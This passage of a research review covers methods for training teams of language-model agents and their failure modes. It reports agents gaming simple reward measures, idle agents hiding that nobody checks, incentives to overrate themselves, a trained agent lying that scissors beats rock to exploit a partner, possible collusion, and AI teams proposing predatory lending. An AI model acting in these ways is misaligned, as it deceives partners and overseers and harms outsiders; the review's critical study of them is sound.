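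The misalignment rate is also hard to interpret. Gemini judges an agent's own output by how useful it will be to the rest of the team, so L is already a forecast of the team's success, and a misalignment case may just be a wrong forecast. Gemini also has to pick one of the two outputs as better even when both final answers are correct. A judge that picked at random would produce a misalignment rate of 37.5% for an agent early in the chain.

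Accuracy is a clearer measure. Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the chain's average rose from 65.3% to 70.4%. A second team, in which several agents work in parallel and another combines their answers, rose from 68.3% to 71.1%. When the program scored only L, the chain reached 67.8%, so looking beyond the agent's own output added about 2.6 points. Leaving out the misalignment cases lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

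Much of the improvement didn't require a team, though. A similar search raised a single agent from 65.3% to 68.9%, only 1.5 points below the optimised chain of four.

The prompts that Wang and colleagues print contain detailed procedures but no shared objective of the kind Cosentino and colleagues recommend. In mathematics, the second predictor's new prompt includes the line "You MUST derive the solution independently" and forbids copying earlier reasoning. Few people would think to put these instructions in a prompt about teamwork, but the search apparently found that this agent helped the team more by ignoring most of what its teammates had written.

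### Instructions for both ends of a message

Sometimes two prompts have to change together. *From Agents to Edges* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sees the values 10 and 10 and correctly reports a mean of 10. A second agent holds the value 100 and has to find the mean of all three. If it averages 10 and 100, it gets 55 instead of 40. The first agent has to report how many values it saw, and the second has to use that number. Changing only one prompt may not help, as in the single-block traps that Ilin and Richtárik describe.

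Lin and colleagues' method, PACO, therefore treats each link between two agents as one unit. It proposes instructions for the sender and receiver along with a shared convention, runs the whole team, and keeps changes that raise the team's score against known correct answers. The test team was a chain of four GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Only the first two received evidence, and each received a different part, so facts had to be passed on correctly at every handover.

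The researchers optimised the prompts on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and then tested them unchanged on two other datasets. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. GEPA is a general prompt optimiser that also uses correct answers.

| Prompts | HotpotQA | DROP | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 41.6 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
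| **MASPO** | 46.4 | 15.7 | 25.1 |
| **GEPA** | 68.8 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| **PACO** | 72.2 | 55.0 | 45.1 |

On a stricter HotpotQA measure that also checks the cited evidence, PACO raised the score from 30.0 to 61.3. But the experiment provides little evidence that the gain came from changing both ends together. With a smaller search budget, PACO reached 49.4 on this measure, compared with 48.4 when the program changed the sender's instructions, the receiver's instructions and the convention separately. Repeated runs of PACO differed by up to 1.5 points, so the one-point gap may be due to chance.

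The MASPO row is more worrying because its prompts helped on the dataset used for the search but made the team much worse on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Lin and colleagues suggest that the preferences of MASPO's judge may have diverged from the task score. Invalid answers counted as zero, so formatting may explain part of the decline. In either case, the agents got better at producing what the judge preferred without getting reliably better at answering questions.

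### One reward for the whole team

A developer who can change the models' weights can train them on the joint result. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MAGRPO, which adapts GRPO to teams. For each task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every agent its own prompt and run the whole team G times. Within a turn, the agents respond at the same time.
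2. Calculate one joint reward for each turn of each run. The return R_t⁽ᵍ⁾ is the sum of run g's rewards from turn t to the end.
3. Subtract the average return of the G runs to get the run's advantage:

   Â_t⁽ᵍ⁾ = R_t⁽ᵍ⁾ − (1/G) Σ_k R_t⁽ᵏ⁾

4. Adjust each agent's weights θ_i to increase

   J(θ_i) = E[(1/G) Σ_g Â_t⁽ᵍ⁾ log π_θi(a_i,t⁽ᵍ⁾ | h_i,t⁽ᵍ⁾)]

Here a_i,t is agent i's response, h_i,t is what it has seen and written so far, and π_θi is the probability that it gives that response. If four runs earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes every agent's response in the first run more likely and every agent's response in the last two less likely. Unlike standard GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

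The writing experiments used two Qwen3-1.7B agents on two tasks. In the first, one agent summarised a Reddit post briefly and the other summarised it in detail. In the second, each agent wrote half of a paper's introduction from its abstract. The reward combined three simple measures: the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the number of transition words such as "however". The table shows the total reward as a percentage of the maximum.

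| Writers | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| **Single untrained model, Qwen3-4B** | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| **Two untrained, in parallel** | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| **Two untrained, one after the other** | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| **Two untrained, after one discussion** | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| **Two trained with MAGRPO** | 94.5 | 93.1 |

The trained agents learned to coordinate without communicating. Most of the gain on summaries came from the length measure, which rose from 26% for the untrained parallel pair to 99% for the trained pair. But no part of the reward measures whether a summary is true or mentions the main point of the post. If the company trained its two editors this way, they could earn the maximum score for a briefing that left out the factory's safety record or made it up. Liu and colleagues present the reward measures as simple stand-ins for more complex reward models.

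The single writer also received no training on the reward, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of using more than one agent. The coding experiments are better in this respect. Two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents wrote a Python program together, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function. Their reward depended on correct structure, valid syntax and passing tests, with a bonus if the main function used the helper. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues built from problems that two agents can usefully divide.

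| Programmers | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Single 7B model, untrained** | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| **Single 7B model, trained** | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| **Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel** | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| **Two 3B models, trained, one turn** | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| **Two 3B models, trained, with error reports** | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The team in the last row got a second attempt after seeing its errors, so that row isn't a fair comparison with the single models. With one turn, the trained team did worse than the trained single model on ordinary problems and better on divisible ones. Training a team therefore seems to help mainly when the task can be divided.

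The cooperation score improved more than the test results. On HumanEval, it rose from 23% to 83%, but the main agent can earn the bonus with a function that only wraps the helper, which Liu and colleagues saw on problems too simple to divide. In other cases, the main agent added backup code in case the helper was wrong, which is sensible when the two agents can't communicate.

### Rewarding an agent that did nothing

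Suppose MAGRPO trains a team in which a planner can send a solver either a plan or a blank message. The team earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In four runs on one problem, the planner sends one blank message and three plans. The solver answers correctly after the blank message and after one of the plans.

| Run | Planner sends | Reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Blank | 1 | +0.5 |
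| **2** | Plan | 1 | +0.5 |
| **3** | Plan | 0 | −0.5 |
| **4** | Plan | 0 | −0.5 |

The solver did all the work in the first run, but training also makes the planner's blank message more likely. It makes the plans in the last two runs less likely, even if they were good and the solver made a mistake.

Such errors cancel out over many runs. If the solver succeeds 70% of the time with a plan and 50% without one, plans lead to a higher team reward on average. But individual comparisons are noisy. If one run with a plan is compared with one where the planner sends a blank message, the two have the same result half the time, and the agents learn nothing. Only the run with a plan succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and only the run with a blank message succeeds in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. So in 30% of the pairs with different results, the planner learns to stay silent. More agents add more noise, and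 any small bias in the training method can then have a large effect.

### Why one agent went quiet

In ReMA, an existing method for training a team on mathematics problems, a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns. The planner sets subtasks, the reasoning agent carries them out, and the final answer determines the reward for both. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that after training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written.

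To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. An instruction against trivial replies narrowed this gap but didn't restore the reasoning agent's original influence.

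Zhang and colleagues blame lazy agents on ReMA's training objective, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. Suppose two successful runs each have an advantage of 0.6, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn gets a weight of 0.3 in the short run and 0.1 in the long one, so a blank reply that leads to the short run gets three times the reinforcement of a useful reply that leads to the long one. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent were indeed shorter.

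I doubt this is the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues state that the short run is also penalised less when both runs fail, but by their formula its penalty per turn is three times as large. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reward and the extra penalty cancel on average.

Their remedy removes the division by the number of turns. It also adds a reward for influential messages, averaging each message's estimated influence over similar messages in other runs so that the estimate depends less on one wording. Finally, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this if it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

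| Training | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| **Team, prompts only** | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| **Team, ReMA** | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| **Single agent, GRPO** | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| **Team, with the remedy** | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With the plain shared reward, the team did worse than one agent trained alone. With the full remedy it did better, and each part of the remedy seems to help. Putting the division back lowered the 7B team's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3 to 47.9, so the division probably does some harm even if the theory behind this is incomplete. Removing the influence reward instead lowered the score to 45.3, and removing restarts lowered it to 50.6.

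However, a misleading message can influence the next agent as much as a helpful one, so only the reward for the final answer discourages influential agents from misleading others. If one agent can do the job alone, silence from the other saves time. But silence is dangerous when the builder relies on the second agent as an independent check, because a high team score can hide that nobody is checking.

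### Paying agents for the difference they make

A more direct way to find an idle agent is to ask how the team would have done without it. The *counterfactual credit* of agent i is

Δ_i = R_team − R_without i

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a team in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. Its method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message, and subtracts the reward for that solo answer from the team's reward to get the Thinker's credit. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker's credit is 1 when only the team is right, 0 when the Solver gets the same result alone, and −1 when the Thinker's message turns a right answer into a wrong one. The solo reward doesn't depend on the Thinker's message, so subtracting it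 leaves the Thinker's preferences between messages unchanged, as with the difference utilities in older work on collectives.

The same method doesn't work for the Solver, because the team can't produce an answer without a Solver. Li and colleagues instead give it a signal that combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets on its own.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems, with all four models tested. These results come from single training runs. Across all the tests in this comparison, CCPO did better in 13 cases and worse in 5. With a different training algorithm, it did better in 4, worse in 3 and tied in 3. CCPO needs extra runs to measure how the Solver does alone, and the main comparisons don't adjust for them.

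Li and colleagues also found that removing the Thinker after CCPO training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points on three models, so the Thinker was contributing. But they don't report the same test for teams trained on the shared reward, so we can't tell whether CCPO made the Thinker contribute more.

Removing one agent at a time can also misassign credit. Suppose two agents can each solve a problem alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit for a success. If both are necessary, removing either one causes a failure, so each gets credit for the entire success. The *Shapley value* avoids this by adding the agents one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. Each agent then gets half the credit in both cases. Calculating the value exactly requires the result for every subset of the team, and ten agents have 1,024 subsets. Zhang and colleagues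 also use averaging, but they average over similar messages and don't calculate Shapley values.

### Comparing a choice with its alternatives

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, compare what an agent did with what it might have done instead. When agents act in a fixed order, the credit for agent k's action is

A_k = E[R | a_1, …, a_k] − E[R | a_1, …, a_k−1]

The first term is the expected team reward once agent k has acted, and the second is the expected reward just before. Suppose the planner in the example sends plans and blank messages equally often. The team succeeds 70% of the time after a plan and 50% after a blank message, so the average is 60%. The credit is therefore 0.1 for a plan and −0.1 for a blank message, whether or not the solver makes a mistake in that run.

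These expectations are unknown in practice, and estimating them by running the team again would take a lot of computation. COSAC sorts each agent's outputs into a few categories and uses regression to estimate how much each category adds to the team reward. It then samples alternative actions and the later agents' responses to them, and uses the regression to predict the resulting team rewards. This takes more text generation but no further scoring by tests or judges.

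In a simulated game where the correct credit was known, COSAC's error in assigning credit with 16 agents was about a thirtieth of MAGRPO's. The more accurate credit made less difference to learning. MAGRPO came slightly closer to the best possible reward with two agents (a shortfall of 0.116, against 0.125 for COSAC), while COSAC came closer with ten (0.102, against 0.125 for MAGRPO).

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four Qwen3-0.6B agents on ten science questions. They varied how much the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer and how much on each agent being correct.

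| Reward depends on | MAGRPO | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct consensus** | 0.838 ± 0.043 | 0.910 ± 0.039 |
| **An equal mix** | 0.897 ± 0.047 | 0.925 ± 0.028 |
| **Individual correctness** | 0.922 ± 0.027 | 0.903 ± 0.038 |

These final rewards suggest that individual credit helps most when the agents have to agree. The evidence is weak, though, because the ranges overlap in every row and there were only ten questions. The pattern is also odd, since COSAC's regression adds up a separate contribution from each agent, which suits a reward for individual correctness better than one for consensus.

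In a second game, two agents each choose a number and earn a reward only if both numbers are odd or both are even. Neither choice has any value by itself, so a model with separate contributions can't represent the reward. With such a model, COSAC's shortfall was 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Adding terms for pairs of choices reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of these terms can grow very quickly with team size.

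In a coding experiment, four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised a program. COSAC's average shortfall during training was 61% smaller than MAGRPO's, but one task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC's main benefit here was faster learning.

Accurate credit doesn't help a team leave a bad equilibrium. If both agents in the A-or-B game have settled on B, a perfect credit method assigns a loss to an agent that tries A, so that agent learns to stay with B. If the agents act in turn, the first could get credit for choosing A only if the second already tends to follow.

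### New partners, honest reports and safety

These studies mainly report task accuracy or the training reward itself. The results show that teams can coordinate better towards a score, but some scores measure what people want much better than others. Unit tests cover a good deal of what a programmer wants from a short function, whereas a reader wants much more from a summary than transition words.

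Agents trained together may also learn habits that only work with familiar partners. Liu and colleagues' main agent had to guess what the helper function did without seeing it, so it may have learned that particular helper's style. The copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned different driving conventions failed for a similar reason. A good test would pair a trained agent with one it had never worked with.

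The closest experiments addressed different questions. Wang and colleagues moved their optimised prompts to four other models, and average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points each time, but they replaced the whole team at once. Li and colleagues trained a team of two different models, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5. With a shared reward, the team's MATH500 score rose from 73.6% to 87.2%, but the two models had trained together.

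Honesty needs to be tested separately because some methods give agents a reason to misreport. In SEPO, another method from Li and colleagues, the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. Each agent's reward is the team's result, +1 or −1, adjusted by up to 0.2 based on these ratings. An agent with a larger share of the ratings gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one. If the team is right more than half the time, an agent that can't tell whether the current answer is correct gains on average by overrating itself. Li and colleagues warn that agents could exploit the ratings, but their main experiments measure only accuracy.

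Safety gets little attention in this research. In Zhang's survey of representative work as of May 2026, ten of the eleven groups of academic training methods, including those with MAGRPO and ReMA, have no entry under safety, and the eleventh has only indirect evidence. The survey also mentions one project that trains attackers and defenders together for safety. With most of the other methods, a team could become better at passing tests and worse at refusing harmful requests without the usual evaluation detecting it.

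## Training agents whose private rewards conflict

Liu and colleagues trained writing and programming agents on one joint score, so no agent could gain at its partner's expense. Agents from different companies will more often train on their own results, which can put them in a social dilemma. Training them together could then either help them escape an equilibrium that is bad for all of them or lead them into one.

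### What ordinary training teaches

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of agents on three games of ten rounds each. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the two actions. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In another game, the agents divide hats, books and balls, and each can see how much the other values the items.

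The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information. In each round, the agents divide ten coins, and each holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Both agents then see the hands and requests, so each learns of any lie before the next round.

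If the agents are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, that agent gets a reward of 100 and the other gets 0, an average of 50. If both ask for ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. But asking for more never gives an agent fewer coins in the current round, so an agent that ignores later rounds always asks for ten.

Models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained with a version of GRPO that rewards each agent only for its own payoff. Each model played against itself, and every model became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them were partly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

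Removing the temptation to defect doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a Stag Hunt, in which hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and gives both players their best result. In 90% of ordinary training runs, both agents ended up hunting hares, the worse equilibrium.

### Training agents to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues' remedy is Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) before it was used on language models. The method assumes that an agent's partner favours actions from which it expects a higher payoff. The agent can therefore influence its partner by acting so that cooperation raises the partner's payoff and exploitation lowers it.

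Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action in round t according to its advantage A_t. Here, this is the agent's payoff from that round onwards, with later rounds counting for less, minus the average from other games with the same random setup. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

C_t = A_t + βγA′_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k

where A′_t is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far. If it has done well, training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training discourages them.

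For example, take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the first round was 1, the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.81, so C_t is 0.31 and training makes cooperation more likely. If its first-round advantage was −1, C_t is −1.31 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

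The algorithm needs both agents' rewards during training. Afterwards, the agent uses only what it can see in the game.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way in eight runs per game. For comparison, they trained other agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Trained on | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
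|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of payoffs** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of the rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but did very badly against a greedy agent. The greedy agent earned only 0.7 more than the cooperators earned among themselves, while its partner earned 32.4 less. An honest agent that asked for all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would have averaged 25 against a greedy partner. The cooperators averaged 17.5, so they apparently asked for too little in some rounds when they had the winning hand.

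When paired with an agent trained by Advantage Alignment, a greedy partner earned 30.0 and a cooperative partner, trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, earned 37.1, so greed was no longer the better strategy. The results were similar with hats, books and balls. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against a greedy program, they got 82.0 and the program got 86.5. A program that always cooperated got 68.3 against the greedy program, which got 141.7.

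These averages include failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents. If those two scored 27.5 when paired with agents of the same kind, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

The failed runs may also explain why the agents seemed to exploit cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1. If the two failed agents did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. For hats, books and balls, the same calculation still gives the successful agents about 131 and their partners about 114, so those agents probably did exploit unconditional cooperators.

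Training was also fragile. The agent became greedy in every run that left out the new term. It also became greedy in the game with hats, books and balls when it didn't practice against earlier versions of itself. All three runs of Olmo 3 7B with the settings used for Qwen broke down into malformed output.

Simply telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

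### Opponents that learn to exploit

A fixed greedy opponent is a fairly easy test, because an agent only has to notice the greed and stop giving. Piche and colleagues therefore also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against one fixed partner.

After about 50 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter agent began to outscore GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in Trust-and-Split. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for the coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano was also exploitable, though the researchers tested it in only one run.

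The new agents found no such trick against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, and learned to cooperate with them. This is better evidence than the fixed opponents provide, but the new agents were also based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a more capable opponent might find a weakness they missed.

### Making effort pay

A builder can also change the private rewards so that working hard is in each agent's interest. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do this for a chain of models that work on one answer in turn. Their method, MAC-SPGG, treats this as a public goods game in which the agents contribute effort. Agent i's reward is

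R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n)C − P·1(C < B) + γ(c_i/B)C

Here ℓ_i is the cost of the agent's effort, C is the score of the final answer, and n is the number of agents, so ρ/n is each agent's share of the score. Every agent receives a penalty P if the answer misses the target B. The last term, which is new, is a bonus that grows with both the score c_i of the agent's own output and the final score.

The aim is to make exerting effort the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response from every point the game could reach, even points it never reaches in practice. This rules out empty threats, and one can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last move.

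Suppose one agent writes a draft and a second turns it into the final answer. A careless draft scores 4 and a careful one 7. The second agent can pass the draft on unchanged or revise it carefully, which adds 3 points. Each agent's reward is half the final score, minus 2 if it worked carefully.

Without the bonus, working adds 1.5 to the second agent's reward and subtracts 2, so it passes on any draft it gets without working on it. The first agent accounts for this. A careful draft would also add 1.5 to its reward and subtract 2, so it writes a careless one. The answer scores 4 and each agent gets 2, although each would get 3 if both worked.

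With the bonus set at γ = 0.2 and B = 10 and no penalty, the second agent's work after a careful draft raises its bonus from 0.98 to 2, for a total gain of 2.52. After a careless draft, the gain is 2.16. Both gains exceed the cost of 2, so the second agent always works. Given that, a careful draft raises the first agent's bonus from 0.56 to 1.4, for a total gain of 2.34, so the first agent works too and the answer scores 10.

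Liang and colleagues prove that a unique equilibrium of this kind exists, but under a condition that makes the bonus largely unnecessary. Their proof requires ρ/n to be greater than the highest cost of improving the score by one point. In the example, each agent's share would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.67 per point. Three extra points would then earn an agent more than 2 even without a bonus, so there would be no dilemma.

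Contributions can also be unequal. In a simulation from an earlier version of the paper (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the second and third agents contributed the maximum of 1, while the first contributed only 0.267. In that version's calculations, an agent's bonus depends on the previous agent's contribution, so the first agent doesn't get one.

### What the redesigned reward achieved

The experiments used a chain of SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Training adjusted only a small network for each agent, which chose six settings, such as the maximum length and randomness of the agent's output. The language models themselves did not change, so "effort" meant choosing better settings, and no model learned to weigh the downsides to itself against the group's result.

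The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of programming (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | HumanEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best single model** | 72.6 | 70 | 92 |
| **Best other team method** | 70.7 | 71 | 89 |
| **MAC-SPGG, agents see the previous output** | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| **MAC-SPGG, agents see all earlier outputs** | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

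The gains over a single model are small, and neither version scores highest on all three tests. The MMLU test had only 100 questions, so a lead of five points could be chance. Liang and colleagues report that both versions used fewer tokens per task than the other team methods, and the fewest when agents saw only the previous output, but they show this only in a graph.

Turning the mechanism off seems to do much more damage, but mostly because the mechanism was making up for harm done by the chain itself. A chain of three Qwen models, each seeing only the previous output, scored 94% on GSM8K with the mechanism and 77% without it. One Qwen model working alone scored 89% even without worked examples in its prompt, so 12 of the 17 points gained only brought the chain back to that level. The experiments also did not include training the settings on the final score alone, so we can't tell whether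 the bonus helped or any sensible reward would have done as well.

The order of the agents mattered more than what they could see. GSM8K scores were between 61% and 72% when the smallest model went last, and between 90% and 96% when either of the larger models did.

### Rewarding opposed negotiators for a common aim

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave agents conflicting goals in their prompts but removed the conflict from the reward. Two copies of Qwen3-14B received a dilemma and opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. One copy learned, while the other was a frozen snapshot of the learner's current version. Training used 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas.

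The agents talked for up to seven turns. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on one concrete plan. If they had, the learning agent wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an aim that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they never agreed, the reward was 0. GRPO compared eight negotiations of the same dilemma and adjusted the learning agent's contributions to the conversation, not the write-up.

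A different judge, GPT-5.2, then compared the trained and original models' solutions to 100 new dilemmas. With some randomness in the agents' responses, it preferred the trained model's solution in 63% of the comparisons it judged consistently. Negotiations also became shorter, falling from an average of 2.07 rounds to 1.64. A model trained towards Collective Agency without negotiating won only 42% of its comparisons with the original, so training towards that aim alone did not make it better at resolving conflicts.

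Other abilities changed little. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.9% on instruction following and fell from 28.6% to 26.6% on difficult science questions. Scores on two 30-question competition mathematics tests each rose by about two percentage points, which is less than one question.

The reward does not measure how well the solution serves either persona. Since failing to agree earns nothing, an agent can raise its reward by giving in. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' hotel negotiations, the customer's agents gave in too easily even without such training.

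One of the printed examples also casts doubt on the judge, GPT-5.2. In it, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model's answer is to persuade the client to come forward, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but the client may refuse. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer even though it criticised the original model's answer for the same kind of overpromising.

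### Partners outside the team

Training agents on the sum of everyone's rewards worked best when every agent was trained the same way. A builder who controls the whole team has little reason to prefer reciprocity, which scored lower in Trust-and-Split and failed in a quarter of the runs. The builder still has to deal with idle agents, since a summed reward is a team reward. But agents trained on the summed reward are also the clearest case of exploitability, because their training gives them no reason to protect their own payoff.

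Redesigned private rewards can also leave an agent open to exploitation, although Liang and colleagues did not test this. In the two-agent example, suppose the first agent comes from another company and gets no bonus. It writes a careless draft because it receives 3.5 for that and only 3 for a careful one. The second agent still does its work because its bonus makes this worthwhile. Without counting the bonus, it receives 1.5, less than the 2 it would get if both were careless.

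Anantaprayoon and colleagues also did not test their agents with outside partners. The agents practised only with copies of the same model instructed to consider the other side's objective. A stubborn partner could do well against an agent that has learned to avoid ending without a deal.

Reciprocity is the only one of these designs with direct evidence of resistance to outsiders, but it requires agents to meet repeatedly and see what their partner did. Punishment is also easiest to target when an agent has only one partner, which is why *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) covers only two-player games. If one member of a ten-agent team stops contributing to a shared result, an agent that responds by withholding its own contribution also punishes the eight others.

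Even successful reciprocity protects only the agents in the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can amount to collusion, and two colluding pricing agents would pass every test of exploitability described here.

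## Teams that share a goal but drop safety aims

A team can also harm outsiders even when its agents have no private goals to collude over. Many jobs have an aim that applies to the whole result, such as not hurting the people it affects. When a manager splits the job into parts, it may leave this aim out of all of them, even though every agent is working for the team.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the ethics of a single agent and a team by giving both the same tasks.

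### Ten clients and two programs

Ten of the 12 tasks take place in a simulated consultancy. In each, a client asks for a proposal, and the obvious way to make money resembles conduct that a US federal agency has taken action against. In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often low-income households and members of certain minorities, who tend to refinance their loans and pay late fees. The lender Countrywide paid $335 million to settle a similar case.

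The team's agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They email each other over several rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent also gets the list of roles and has to simulate the discussion before it writes.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coders, who approve each other's work. One program recommends 50 news articles that should attract many views and avoid misinformation, but in this data misinformation gets more views. The other program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so a program that saves money risks missing cases.

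The researchers scored the programs by running them on new data. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria come from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows, for two Claude models, how far teams scored above or below single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
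|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| **News** | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| **Sepsis** | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps between the single agent and the team. In their blog summary, Shen and colleagues report that the single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes and steering them into refinancing every 18 months.

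The scoring exaggerates this contrast a little. Proposals lose points on the business criteria for switching to a "more ethical problem", and a refusal gets nearly full marks for ethics, so an agent that refuses gets extreme scores on both scales. But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the consultancy gap only shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7.

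The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers couldn't measure how much raters agree, but the gap is too large to be just an artifact of the original grading.

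The ethics gap between teams and single agents depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy and on sepsis but stayed the same on news. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Neither GPT result is very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format. The workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the pattern "across all settings", but the "can be" in the later title is more accurate.

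### How the ethical aim got lost

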